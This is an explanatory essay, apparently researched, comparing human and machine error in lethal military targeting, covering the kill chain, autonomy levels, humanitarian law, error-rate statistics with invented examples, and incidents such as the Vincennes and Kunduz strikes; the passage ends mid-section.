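# Human and machine error in lethal targeting decisions, and whether a human should stay in the loop

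## Who makes the decision in a modern strike?

Targeting is the process of choosing which people and objects to attack, matching a weapon to each and deciding whether to fire. In a modern military, this work passes through sensor operators, intelligence analysts, planners and commanders, some of whom may be thousands of kilometres from the target. Software now does part of this work. Some programs sort surveillance images and propose targets to an analyst, and some weapons select their target after launch.

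People and machines both make targeting errors. For more than a decade, soldiers, lawyers, engineers and philosophers have argued about which errs more often, and whether a person should have to approve each killing regardless of the answer. To follow the argument, a reader needs to know where in a strike mistakes can happen, and who or what is acting when they do.

### One strike, step by step

*JP 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on targeting, divides a strike into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers often call this sequence the kill chain. The Pentagon has revised the manual since, most recently in April 2026, but according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV, the 2018 edition is still the latest public one.

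Suppose a drone's camera shows a truck pulling up beside a farmhouse at night, and an intelligence officer suspects the truck is carrying a rocket launcher.

In the "find" step, the staff work out what they are looking at. They may judge it a target that needs a quick attack, hand it to the slower process for targets known in advance, put it on the no-strike list, or drop it. If they can't tell what it is, they keep looking.

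Next they "fix" the truck by turning more sensors on it to confirm what it is and exactly where it is. This step produces a "positive identification", which the Joint Chiefs define as one based on observed characteristics, such as the object's appearance, its electronic emissions or its reply to a friend-or-foe signal. The definition gives no figure for how sure the analyst has to be.

Then someone has to "track" the truck, which means keeping it in view until the strike has had its effect. If the sensors lose it behind a row of trees, the staff have to fix it again and perhaps find it again, because the next truck to come out may be a different one.

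Most of the decisions happen in the step called "target". Staff check the truck against the law of war, the no-strike list and the rules of engagement (the orders on when a force may shoot). They choose a munition that will destroy the truck and, ideally, leave the farmhouse standing. They estimate how many civilians the blast would kill or injure, using a standard method that produces a casualty figure for each type of weapon. The Joint Chiefs rule out deciding on a strike "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". If the expected harm exceeds a set limit, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the president. Otherwise a commander with the right authority approves or refuses the strike.

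To "engage" is to pass the order to a crew and fire. Crew and controllers are supposed to keep checking the identification during this step so that they can react if the scene changes. The last step is "assess", in which staff first check whether the weapon hit and what it damaged, and may then recommend a second strike. At this stage, a truck that held vegetables can look much the same as one that held rockets.

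Planned targets go through the same six steps, but there the steps mostly confirm what a commander has already approved from a prepared list.

Tracking and every later step rely on the identification made in the "fix" step. The estimate of civilian harm counts the people near the truck. If the driver is a farmer, the estimate leaves him out, because the staff have entered him as the target. The legal check can catch the mistake, but only if somebody reconsiders what the truck is.

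The steps can also merge. The Joint Chiefs observe that when one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapon, its crew may find and fix a target almost at once, then attack after a "much abbreviated" round of coordination and approval. This doesn't require artificial intelligence, and faster attacks were reducing the time for second thoughts well before the software arrived.

### Where the software acts

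Much of the current software works on the early steps. Outlook India (2026), a survey of military uses of AI, describes programs that process battlefield images, recognise equipment and track movement. Under the revised American manual, NDTV reported, AI would compare data from several sensors to see whether they agree. Several targeting experts hope for a more modest tool that would automatically check against public sites such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review.

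Software of this sort is a decision-support system, which proposes, ranks or identifies targets while a person decides whether to strike. Israel's military describes its own tools in a way that fits the term. By its account, as reported by Outlook India, the software helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, human analysts identify the targets, authorised officers approve them, and operational commanders decide whether to attack. This is the military's description of itself, and it leaves unclear how much work each of those people does on a target that the software helped to bring forward.

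The US Department of Defense, in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that watches over the law of war, uses nearly the same words. *Target Selection by Machines*, from the Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at the West Point military academy, distinguishes these weapons from decision-support tools by their capacity to select a target without a human.

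Under the American definitions, an operator who launches a missile at a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected the targets, even if the missile steers itself for the last few kilometres. An operator who launches it at any tank of a certain model has not selected the target, because the weapon's sensors determine which tank it hits. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the expert group that discusses these weapons in Geneva made the same distinction in September 2026, saying that a group of targets counts as chosen by people only if the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined it themselves.

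### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually sort weapons by the place of the human in this process.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each strike before it happens. Ukraine's newest interceptor drones, which hunt Russia's long-range attack drones, work this way, according to the defence ministry in Outlook India. The operator selects the incoming drone and orders the attack, and the interceptor then guides itself to the target.

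With a human on the loop, the system strikes on its own while a person watches and can stop it. The usual example is the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that shoots at missiles approaching a ship. Sailors turn it on and can turn it off, but they don't approve each burst.

In an out-of-the-loop strike, the system selects and attacks a target with no person able to intervene in time. Israel's Harpy, a munition that can circle over an area for up to two and a half hours after launch and dives on enemy radars, comes close to this. *The Debate About Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Has Reached a Fever Pitch* (Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, 2021) places the Harpy between the upper tiers of autonomy because its users commonly program specific and limited objectives into it beforehand.

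The Phalanx is also hard to classify. Under the scheme in *Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry on autonomous weapons, it belongs out of the loop, because a sailor's ability to monitor and react is so far below the machine's. On that view, a stop button that nobody can press in time hardly counts as control, and the difference between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" is a matter of degree. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* gives the example of C-RAM, a land-based defence against rockets and mortar shells, which can fit more than one official American definition depending on the mode its crew has chosen. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the common definition of an autonomous weapon also covers mundane systems that armies have owned for decades. Heather Roff, a scholar quoted in the Future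 of Life Institute's *Problem Defining Autonomous Weapons*, calls the whole idea of keeping a human "in the loop" unhelpful.

The loop labels are useful shorthand, but they have no agreed legal force. In September 2026 the Geneva group adopted by consensus a report that includes a description of autonomous weapons. States then gave themselves two more years to write an instrument and, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), have not settled whether it will be binding.

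On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. A New York Times investigation, summarised by Outlook India, concluded that operators directed the drone towards the station and that its onboard image-recognition software then picked the exact object to hit, probably the propane tanks. The evidence comes from wreckage and from Ukrainian commanders and specialists, and Russia has not confirmed the account. If it is right, the people who sent the drone there made the most important decision, whether or not one calls that human control.

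### The rules a strike must satisfy

Whether a person or a machine selects the target, every attack must meet the same three requirements under international humanitarian law, the part of international law that governs the conduct of war.

Distinction means that an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objects. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting.

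Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. The rule sets no ratio. Whether a strike breaks it depends on what the attacker expected, regardless of whether the strike kills many civilians or none.

Precautions in attack are feasible steps to spare civilians. They include checking that the target is what it seems to be, choosing a weapon and time that will do less harm, and calling off the attack if it becomes clear that something is wrong.

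In the truck example, distinction depends on the "fix" step and the legal check that follows. Proportionality depends on the casualty estimate, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff present as information for the commander's judgment. Precautions continue throughout the sequence until impact. The person who activates an autonomous weapon has to make these judgments in advance, from a general description of the target, without knowing which object the weapon will strike or when. Civilians may arrive between activation and the strike, a wait that can last two and a half hours with a Harpy.

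### What kind of mistake

Civilians die in strikes for quite different reasons, and arguments about machine accuracy go astray when people lump the reasons together.

Here, a wrongful strike is one in which a person or machine mistook a civilian, a friendly soldier or a protected object for a lawful target. The strike on the farmer in the truck is an example.

Foreseen civilian deaths do not result from misidentification. The truck really does carry a launcher, the staff know that a family is asleep in the farmhouse, and the commander decides that the target is worth the risk to them. Whether or not that decision is lawful or humane, the commander would face the same choice with better recognition software.

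In a deliberate unlawful attack, the attacker knows the people are civilians and strikes them because they are civilians or without caring that they are. Accurate machines offer no protection against an order to do this, and might carry it out more efficiently.

Finally, a weapon can malfunction. The staff identify the truck correctly, the bomb's guidance fails, and it lands on the house.

Official language does not always separate these. The US Department of Defense uses the term "unintended engagement" for force against people or objects that commanders did not intend as targets, and includes excessive collateral damage in it. Its list of causes of "failure" includes software errors, jamming, decoys and human error. The farmer's case fits this definition awkwardly, since the commander did intend to hit that truck but was wrong about what it was. The department adds that reducing failures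 does not mean "never engaging targets", which is fair, because a weapon that never fires will never hit a civilian. Any comparison of people and machines therefore also has to count the real targets that each of them misses, which takes more exact measures than a death count.

It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a strike killed civilians because the target was misidentified or because the weapon missed. In 2026 a strike hit an elementary school beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards in the city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children, and the Pentagon announced an investigation, NDTV reported. The death toll and the school's location are consistent with either explanation.

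The dispute over human approval is mainly about wrongful strikes. The strongest argument for machines is that software could tell a launcher from a vegetable truck more reliably than a tired analyst can. Deliberate atrocities raise questions about orders and obedience, foreseen deaths raise questions about value, and any weapon can malfunction.

The 2026 revision of the American manual, in passages quoted by NDTV, describes current practice as one "in which a human initiates actions" and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, for the same report, that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing the present, while the manual's new chapter is about the future. This leaves open whether a person should still have to approve each strike if a machine misidentified fewer people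 than soldiers do.

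## What does it mean for a machine to be more accurate than a person?

Whether a machine misidentifies fewer people than soldiers do can depend on how the mistakes are counted. An army might truthfully report that its software distinguished fighters from civilians with 97% accuracy in a test, while its analysts managed 89.5%. In a real town, the same software could still misidentify three times as many civilians as the analysts would.

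### Counting the mistakes

A reviewer, human or machine, looks at a person and either flags them as a target or passes them over. A flagged combatant is a true positive and a flagged civilian is a false positive. If the reviewer passes over a combatant, that is a false negative, and a civilian passed over is a true negative. Five measures come out of these four counts:

- False-positive rate = flagged civilians ÷ all civilians observed
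- False-negative rate = missed combatants ÷ all combatants observed
- Base rate = combatants ÷ all people observed
- Precision = flagged combatants ÷ all flagged people
- Accuracy = correct decisions ÷ all decisions

People often confuse the false-positive rate with precision. A false-positive rate of 1% means that the reviewer flags one in a hundred of the civilians they look at. Civilians could still make up 1% or 90% of the target list, depending on how many civilians the reviewer looked at. Specialists get this wrong too. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) lists four different formulas that researchers have used for "false alarm rate", one of which counts missed attacks instead of false alarms. An error rate for a targeting system means very little unless we know what the errors were divided by.

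### Ten thousand people

The following example is invented, and its figures describe no real army or system.

A drone watches a town of 10,000 people, of whom 200 are combatants, so the base rate is 2%. A human reviewer finds 80% of the combatants and wrongly flags 1% of the civilians. A machine finds 97% of the combatants and wrongly flags 3% of the civilians.

| | Human reviewer | Machine |
|---|---|---|
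| Combatants found, of 200 | 160 | 194 |
| Combatants missed | 40 | 6 |
| Civilians flagged, of 9,800 | 98 | 294 |
| Precision | 62% | 40% |
| Accuracy in the town | 98.6% | 97% |
| Accuracy on a balanced test | 89.5% | 97% |

On a test with equal numbers of combatants and civilians, a person who classifies 80% of the combatants and 99% of the civilians correctly scores 89.5%, and a machine that classifies 97% of each group correctly scores 97%. In a town of 200 combatants and 9,800 civilians, the machine is still 17 percentage points more accurate on the combatants, but it is two points less accurate on the much larger group of civilians. About six in ten of the people it identifies as combatants are civilians.

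Measuring accuracy in the town instead of the laboratory doesn't fix the problem. A reviewer who never flagged anyone would be right about all 9,800 civilians and score 98%, which beats the machine.

Lists get worse quickly as real targets get rarer. Engineers have the same trouble with software that looks for damaged buildings in images. In *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), they work out how low the false-positive rate has to be for a given precision, assuming that the software misses nothing:

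False-positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision]

If 5% of a city's buildings are damaged and the engineers want 90% of the alerts to be real, the software can wrongly flag at most 0.58% of the sound buildings. For the town, where the base rate is 2%, the limit is 0.23% of civilians, or about 22 people. Finding more of the real cases barely increases the share of alerts that are real. In one example with a false-positive rate of 5%, raising the share of damage found from 98% to 100% increases precision only from 1.92% to 1.96%.

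The US Army's Patriot batteries, which shoot down missiles and aircraft, went to Iraq in 2003 expecting heavy missile attacks, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that the batteries had to engage, among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Patriots fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents and killed three crew members. With about 60 batteries, the board noted, there were millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. If every battery had seen every flight, one mistake per million observations would have been enough to produce two or three shootdowns.

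The hypothetical machine looks much better where most people are lawful targets. Over a trench system with 8,000 soldiers and 2,000 civilians, more than 99% of the people it flags would be soldiers. It would still flag 60 civilians to the human's 20, but it would miss 240 soldiers where the human would miss 1,600. A commander can therefore learn little about how the machine will perform over the town from its accuracy in the trenches.

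### Who sets the threshold?

Much software of this kind gives each person a score, and somebody has to choose the decision threshold, the score above which a person counts as a target. Renato Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, discusses a press report that an Israeli system called Lavender rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 and proposed everyone above a set number as a militant. The facts are in dispute, and Wolf doesn't vouch for them, but the report illustrates how a threshold works. A higher threshold puts fewer civilians on the list but misses more real fighters.

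Statisticians draw this trade-off as a ROC curve, which plots the share of real targets found against the share of non-targets wrongly flagged, at every threshold. The method suits any decision with two ways to be wrong. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) applies it to an alliance voting on whether to retaliate, where a false positive is a counterattack after a false alarm or against the wrong country.

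The machine in the town also has a curve. If its scores for combatants and for civilians form two bell curves of equal width, a stricter threshold would let it find about 185 combatants while flagging 98 civilians, the same number as the human. A still stricter threshold would let it find 160 combatants, as the human does, while flagging only about 17 civilians. Under this assumption, the machine is better than the human at telling the two groups apart, but somebody has set it to catch nearly every combatant, which means flagging more civilians. With real data, the strictest settings are the hardest to trust, because they depend on extreme scores, and a tester will have seen few of those.

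The setting depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) weights each type of error by a "loss" that somebody has chosen, then averages. If a missed combatant and a flagged civilian count the same, the human in the town scores 138 and the machine, at its original setting, scores 300, where a lower score is better. If a missed combatant counts ten times as much, the human scores 498 and the machine 354. The machine does better once a missed combatant counts as much as about six flagged civilians.

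Engineering cannot determine how many escaped fighters are as bad as one civilian killed by mistake. A fighter who escapes may go on to kill several people, or he may go home. According to a Defense One (2024) article on software that assembles target lists, false positives do little harm when a company is looking for customers, but in targeting the loss "could be an innocent life".

The law doesn't set an exact threshold for doubt either. Under the 1977 treaty that sets out many of the rules on targeting, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat them as one. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, point out that states have nonetheless always attacked with some doubt remaining, and that the treaty doesn't specify how much is too much. They deliberately don't name a figure. A soldier can decide without an exact threshold, and his own probably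 shifts with his orders, his fear and what happened to his unit yesterday. Software that sorts people by score needs a number, so somebody has to choose one. One advantage is that other people can then examine the number and dispute it, provided that the army lets them see it.

### What a fair comparison requires

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed a standard in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019). An autonomous weapon that attacks moving or unexpected targets should have to be proven "significantly better than humans in similar circumstances", both at identifying the target and at reacting to surprises within the rules of engagement. The standard is difficult to apply mainly because it is hard to decide which circumstances count as similar.

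A machine's accuracy can be compared with a person's only if both do the same task. Sorting photographs of tanks from photographs of tractors is a small part of deciding whether to fire at a vehicle. Wolf separates classifying a person as a fighter from finding that person later, and observes that an error at either step can lead to a strike on a civilian. If software gets 90% of its classifications right and then locates the right person 90% of the time, only 81% of its strikes hit the intended fighter, assuming the two kinds of error are unrelated, but a test of the classifier alone would show 90% accuracy. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that debates about military software should always name the exact system and its use. They note that inaccuracy matters more in a system that recommends targets than in an equally inaccurate system that does not.

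A fair comparison also gives people and machines the same sensors, time and information. If the machine receives the raw infrared video and the analyst gets a compressed copy with four seconds to decide, the test mostly measures the effects of video quality and time pressure. Laboratory researchers have repeatedly run into this problem of unequal conditions. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) re-examined a reported gap between human and machine object recognition, which disappeared once they made the conditions more equal. Unequal conditions can also favour people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of experiments in which the human participants receive instructions and practice rounds and the language models get neither.

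The answer also depends on which people the machine is compared with. *H-ARC* (2024), which measured how well people solve a set of visual puzzles, warns that its average describes internet workers paid at a particular rate, and that more time pressure or a different pool of people might have changed it. The range of people and conditions is wider in war. Software could easily be more accurate than a nineteen-year-old at a checkpoint after dark and less accurate than a rested team of analysts with a lawyer in the room. It should be compared with whoever would otherwise make the decision.

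The person in the comparison should have current tools. *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019) describes an experiment in which people searched images for armed individuals, sometimes with help from an object-detection program. With the program, they wrongly marked fewer unarmed people but missed about as many armed ones. An army that tests its new weapon against unaided eyesight is therefore comparing it with a worse alternative than the one it already has. For this reason, the statisticians who weight errors by loss compare the human alone, the human with the software, and the software alone.

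Nathan Wood, a philosopher who writes on autonomous weapons, adds that a weapon's reliability should be judged together with the institution that uses it. A crude radar-seeking weapon that commanders release only over open sea may endanger fewer civilians than a sophisticated one used over a city. Likewise, a person's eyesight matters less if careful staff check what that person thinks they saw.

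### When nobody knows who died

All the measures so far assume that somebody knows which people were combatants. The organisers of a test know because they chose the people or the pictures. After a strike, it is harder to find out. The attacker often has nobody on the ground, many fighters wear no uniform, and the explosion may leave little to identify. Relatives, armed groups and the force that carried out the strike all have their own reasons for describing the dead as they do. Even the Defense Science Board, which was investigating American weapons with American cooperation, complained that there was "often insufficient data" to establish exactly why the Patriots had failed.

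False negatives are even harder to count. To learn how many combatants it missed, a force would have to find out whether each person it did not target was a combatant, and no army does that for a whole town.

A force's reported error rate can therefore depend on what it assumes about the unidentified dead. Suppose the army strikes all 258 people flagged by the human reviewer in the town, 98 of whom were civilians. The true share of wrongful strikes is 38%. Investigators confirm that 80 of the dead were combatants and 10 were civilians, but they can't identify the other 168. The army would report an error rate of 4% (10 of 258) if it counted those 168 as combatants, and 69% (178 of 258) if it counted them as civilians. The evidence supports only a range from 4% to 69%.

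The low figure also reverses the legal presumption. The army is supposed to treat a person as a civilian before a strike if his status is in doubt, but its records count him as a combatant afterwards. This can happen without anyone lying. According to the report that Wolf discusses, Israeli operators checked only that a person proposed by Lavender was male. If an army used the same test after strikes, it would confirm nearly every strike on a man.

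Bad records can distort the comparison between human and machine accuracy. Suppose engineers train software on past strikes and label the dead as the army did. The software learns to flag people who resemble those the army has already killed. If the engineers also test it on those records, it will score well, because the test measures its agreement with the army's earlier decisions, including the wrong ones. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, warns that biased data could lead a system to treat all civilian men as combatants.

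Armies can reduce this ignorance, though not cheaply. They can stage exercises in which they know who everyone is, and send independent investigators to a random sample of strike sites. They can at least publish the number of unidentified dead separately.

### One mistake, many times

Two forces with the same average error rate can carry very different risks. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre (2016) points out that a flaw in one autonomous weapon probably exists in every identical copy. People, he writes, "tend to be idiosyncratic", and thousands of them are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake in the same way. He gives an example from outside targeting. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed across the Pacific, all of them lost their onboard computers as they crossed the international date line, because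 testers hadn't caught how the software would behave there.

In another invented example, a hundred human crews patrol a front, and each has a 2% chance per day of carrying out a wrongful strike, independently of the others. A hundred identical drones patrol a similar front. They make no mistakes on ordinary days, but on one day in a hundred some unforeseen condition, such as an unusual kind of dust, makes every drone strike the wrong target once.

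| | 100 human crews | 100 identical drones |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrongful strikes per day | 2 | 1 |
| Share of days with none | 13% | 99% |
| Standard deviation (a measure of spread) | 1.4 | about 10 |
| Worst day to expect in a hundred | about 6 strikes | 100 strikes |

The drones cause half as many wrongful strikes on average, but they would be very hard to evaluate. A 30-day trial would have a 74% chance of recording no mistakes, which could make the drones look perfect.

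How wrongful strikes are spread over time matters even if fewer people die overall. A hundred in one day could wipe out a village or start a war, and Scharre worries about this sort of escalation, as well as about friendly troops killed in large numbers. The average is also a guess, because an engineer who has never seen the condition that causes such a day can't know whether it turns up one day in a hundred or one day in ten.

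Identical machine failures can also be easier to find and fix. A hundred on the same day are hard to miss, and engineers can then correct every copy at once, whereas two hundred human mistakes scattered over a hundred days may never be recognised as a pattern. That only helps if somebody can stop the drones before they run out of weapons. The example also favours the humans by treating their mistakes as independent, when soldiers share maps, orders and rumours. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists because the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates. As Cummings recounts in Technology and Society, the error came partly from faulty maps and got through the review meant to catch it, so everyone further down the line was working from the same bad information.

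Human mistakes are still likely to vary more than the mistakes of identical copies of a program, and in ways that people have had a long time to learn. Scharre describes an image-recognition program that identified pictures resembling static or wavy lines as animals or other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. A commander who has worked with tired soldiers has some idea of when they will make mistakes, but he would have no such idea about the program, even if it made fewer.

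An army could make the results vary less by launching drones in small batches, or by running several different programs at once so that they don't all fail together. The average result might be somewhat worse if the other programs aren't as good.

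## How often do people strike the wrong target, and why?

No army publishes the share of its targeting decisions that turned out to be mistakes. Researchers rely mostly on records of friendly-fire casualties and strikes that killed civilians. These records don't show the rate of mistakes per decision, the figure needed to compare people with machines.

### Friendly fire

Armies investigate the deaths of their own troops more thoroughly than anyone else's, so friendly-fire figures are probably the most reliable ones on mistaken strikes. In the 1991 Gulf War, by the Pentagon's count, American fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in action, or 24%. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, friendly fire caused 17% of American casualties, according to CNA (2018), a research organisation that works largely for the American military. Before 1991, military writers commonly put the share at about 2%,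 but in 1993 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment called that a serious underestimate.

These shares are friendly-fire casualties divided by all casualties, so they don't measure how often soldiers mistake a friend for an enemy. The share rises when the enemy inflicts fewer casualties, even if soldiers are just as careful. If Iraqi forces had killed ten times as many Americans in 1991, the same 35 friendly-fire deaths would have been 3% of the total, which is close to the old estimate.

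### Counting civilians

From 2014 the United States led a coalition that bombed Islamic State, the jihadist group that had seized much of Iraq and Syria. The coalition has admitted 1,437 civilian casualties. Airwars, a monitoring group that collects local reports of air strikes, estimates that the coalition killed at least 8,198 civilians. Local reports can include people who don't appear in drone footage, but witnesses often can't tell whose aircraft was overhead.

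Neither figure is a count of wrongful strikes. In January 2017 a coalition strike killed at least 15 civilians in a crowded part of Mosul, and the military's assessment attributed the deaths to "unexpected collateral damage". If that assessment is right, the strike may have been aimed at a real target.

The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal came closest to measuring a rate. For *The Uncounted* (New York Times Magazine, 2017), they visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq, interviewed survivors and witnesses, and asked the coalition which strikes were its own. One in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed a civilian. That is about 30 times the rate in the coalition's own figures, which listed 89 such strikes out of more than 14,000 in Iraq, or one in 157.

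In about half of the strikes that killed civilians, Khan and Gopal could find no Islamic State target nearby. This suggests, very roughly, that one strike in ten hit people or buildings that the coalition had mistaken for the enemy. The estimate could be too high, since fighters may have left before the reporters arrived and neighbours may have had reasons not to mention them. The survey also covered only a few populated areas, and strikes on trenches in open country may well have gone better. Still, the reporters visited the sites and talked to people, whereas the coalition relied mainly on its own logs and video, and a reviewer who watches the footage that misled the crew is likely to make the same mistake.

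Even the number of strikes is uncertain in some places. Small Wars Journal reports that the public American database for Afghanistan left out at least 456 air strikes in 2016. Reliable counts of civilian casualties there began only in 2009, the eighth year of the war, according to *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, 2013), which the CNA researcher Larry Lewis wrote for the Pentagon's Joint Staff.

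### Why civilians were hit

Lewis has probably studied more of these incidents than anyone else outside the chain of command. He and his CNA colleagues began with friendly fire, reconstructing each case from investigation reports, combat system data and press coverage. They later applied the same method to civilian deaths. By 2022 they had analysed about 2,000 incidents, mostly from American operations.

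Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) explain in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* that in about half the cases where American troops killed civilians in Afghanistan, they had mistaken the civilians for the enemy and attacked them. Commanders had assumed that the civilians died because they were near a real target. A more precise bomb doesn't help when the troops have misidentified the target, because it is more likely to hit the civilian they aimed at.

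Lewis and Ilachinski apply the figure of one half to incidents, while the 2018 CNA study applies it to casualties. The two shares could differ because an air strike usually harms more people than a shooting at a checkpoint. More importantly, the researchers started from recorded cases of civilian harm, so the figure doesn't show how many strikes went wrong overall, or how often a soldier looked at a farmer and correctly held fire.

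In their CNA study, Lewis and Ilachinski distinguish two ways of misidentifying someone. In a misperception, a civilian looks or acts like a threat. For example, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men in an area where insurgents attacked every day. In a misassociation, someone attaches information about a real enemy to the wrong person or place. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for instance, a pilot connected a report of a threat with a place where there were civilians and friendly troops, and attacked it.

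Many misperceptions in Afghanistan happened when troops acted in self-defence. Troops may fire on someone who shows hostile intent, and intent is easy to misread. A man digging beside a military road could be burying a bomb or clearing a ditch. In Iraq, shootings at checkpoints and around convoys caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005. CNA's analysis of these shootings found that troops tended to open fire from much further away than self-defence required.

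Local knowledge seems to reduce civilian harm. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis observed that operations with Afghan partners tended to harm fewer civilians than operations by foreign troops alone, perhaps because Afghan soldiers could tell unusual behaviour from ordinary behaviour. The comparison isn't controlled, and the partnered operations may also have been easier.

CNA (2024) grouped the causes behind its 2,000 cases into failed communication and command, poor understanding of civilian life in the area, bias and false assumptions, and failure to look for less harmful options. Most of these can happen long before anyone aims a weapon.

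### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force shared with civilian airlines. Seven minutes later the ship launched two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

The official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), found that Aegis, the ship's combat system, accurately recorded the aircraft's course, speed and height, along with a transponder code of the type that airliners use. But Aegis wasn't designed to identify the type of aircraft, so its operators had to work that out. The civilian code didn't settle the matter, because military aircraft could transmit one too. These findings don't support the claim in Kahn, Horowitz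 and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this.

The crew believed they were tracking an Iranian F-14 fighter. Early in the flight, an operator had picked up a single military transponder signal of a type the crew associated with F-14s. It probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had pointed his equipment at the airfield and it didn't automatically follow the departing airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor also checked the flight schedule but found no matching flight, partly because the control room was dark, the time zones differed and the Airbus was late.

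Next, a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship, but the recordings show that it was climbing throughout. His screen and that of the officer who passed the report to the captain would both have shown the climb. The medical team that advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person who is sure of what is happening rejects data that don't fit. The captain had less than a minute to decide once the aircraft came within ten miles.

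According to Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, a popular account and not a strong source, the captain asked about the aircraft using a tracking number that the computer had since reassigned to an American jet, which really was descending. If so, the renumbering helped cause an error that the reviewing general blamed mainly on stress.

The inquiry's senior reviewers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, blamed the circumstances more than the mistakes. He thought the captain would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft was flying straight at him from a military airfield and ignoring his warnings.

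### Four more strikes

In April 1994, the pilots of two American F-15s patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq saw two helicopters, flew past for a closer look and mistook them for Iraqi Hind gunships. The fighters shot down both helicopters, which were US Army Black Hawks, killing all 26 people on board. As Cummings recounts in Technology and Society, a controller on an American radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but a second controller on the same plane, who was talking to the fighters, didn't know this. One government inquiry counted 130 human errors that contributed to the shootdown.

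On 3 October 2015, an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. US Central Command's investigation found that the crew had been looking for a different building, which the Taliban had seized. They had taken off early without a full briefing or the no-strike list, and their data link failed in flight. When their coordinates led them to an empty field, they looked for a building that matched a spoken description and chose the hospital. Headquarters had the hospital on its no-strike list and received the target's coordinates shortly before the crew fired, but nobody there noticed that they matched.

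The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021 came three days after a bomber killed 13 American troops at the city's airport. Analysts expecting another attack followed a white Toyota for about eight hours and thought the containers its driver was loading held explosives. The driver worked for an American aid group, and the containers probably held water. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Afghanistan civilian casualties* (2021) reported that the official review cited "confirmation bias", the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. Marguiles's *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (2025) notes that the Air Force's inspector general also blamed a lack of high-resolution video. The analysts had much more time than the crew of the Vincennes, but the extra time seems to have made them more confident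 in their mistake.

Defenders of autonomous weapons sometimes cite the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, arguing that software with access to civilian flight data would have recognised a scheduled airliner at cruising height. On 17 July 2014 a Russian-made Buk missile, launched from an area of eastern Ukraine that Russian-backed separatists controlled, destroyed the airliner and killed all 298 people on board. A Dutch court convicted three men of murder in 2022 and accepted that the launcher's crew had probably meant to hit a Ukrainian military aircraft.

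The Buk launcher that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014 appears to have been operating without the separate radar and command vehicles that normally accompany it. A machine with only that launcher's radar would have been just as badly informed as the crew. With a live feed of civilian flights, a machine would probably have avoided the mistake, but a human crew could have too. The case is a good argument for connecting air defences to civilian flight data. Such a connection might also have helped Iran, whose forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran in 2020.

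### Which of these mistakes would a machine make?

The strongest argument for automation in the Vincennes case is that fear and fatigue would not affect a machine. It wouldn't become agitated and report a climbing aircraft as descending, and it could compare successive altitude readings faster than any sailor.

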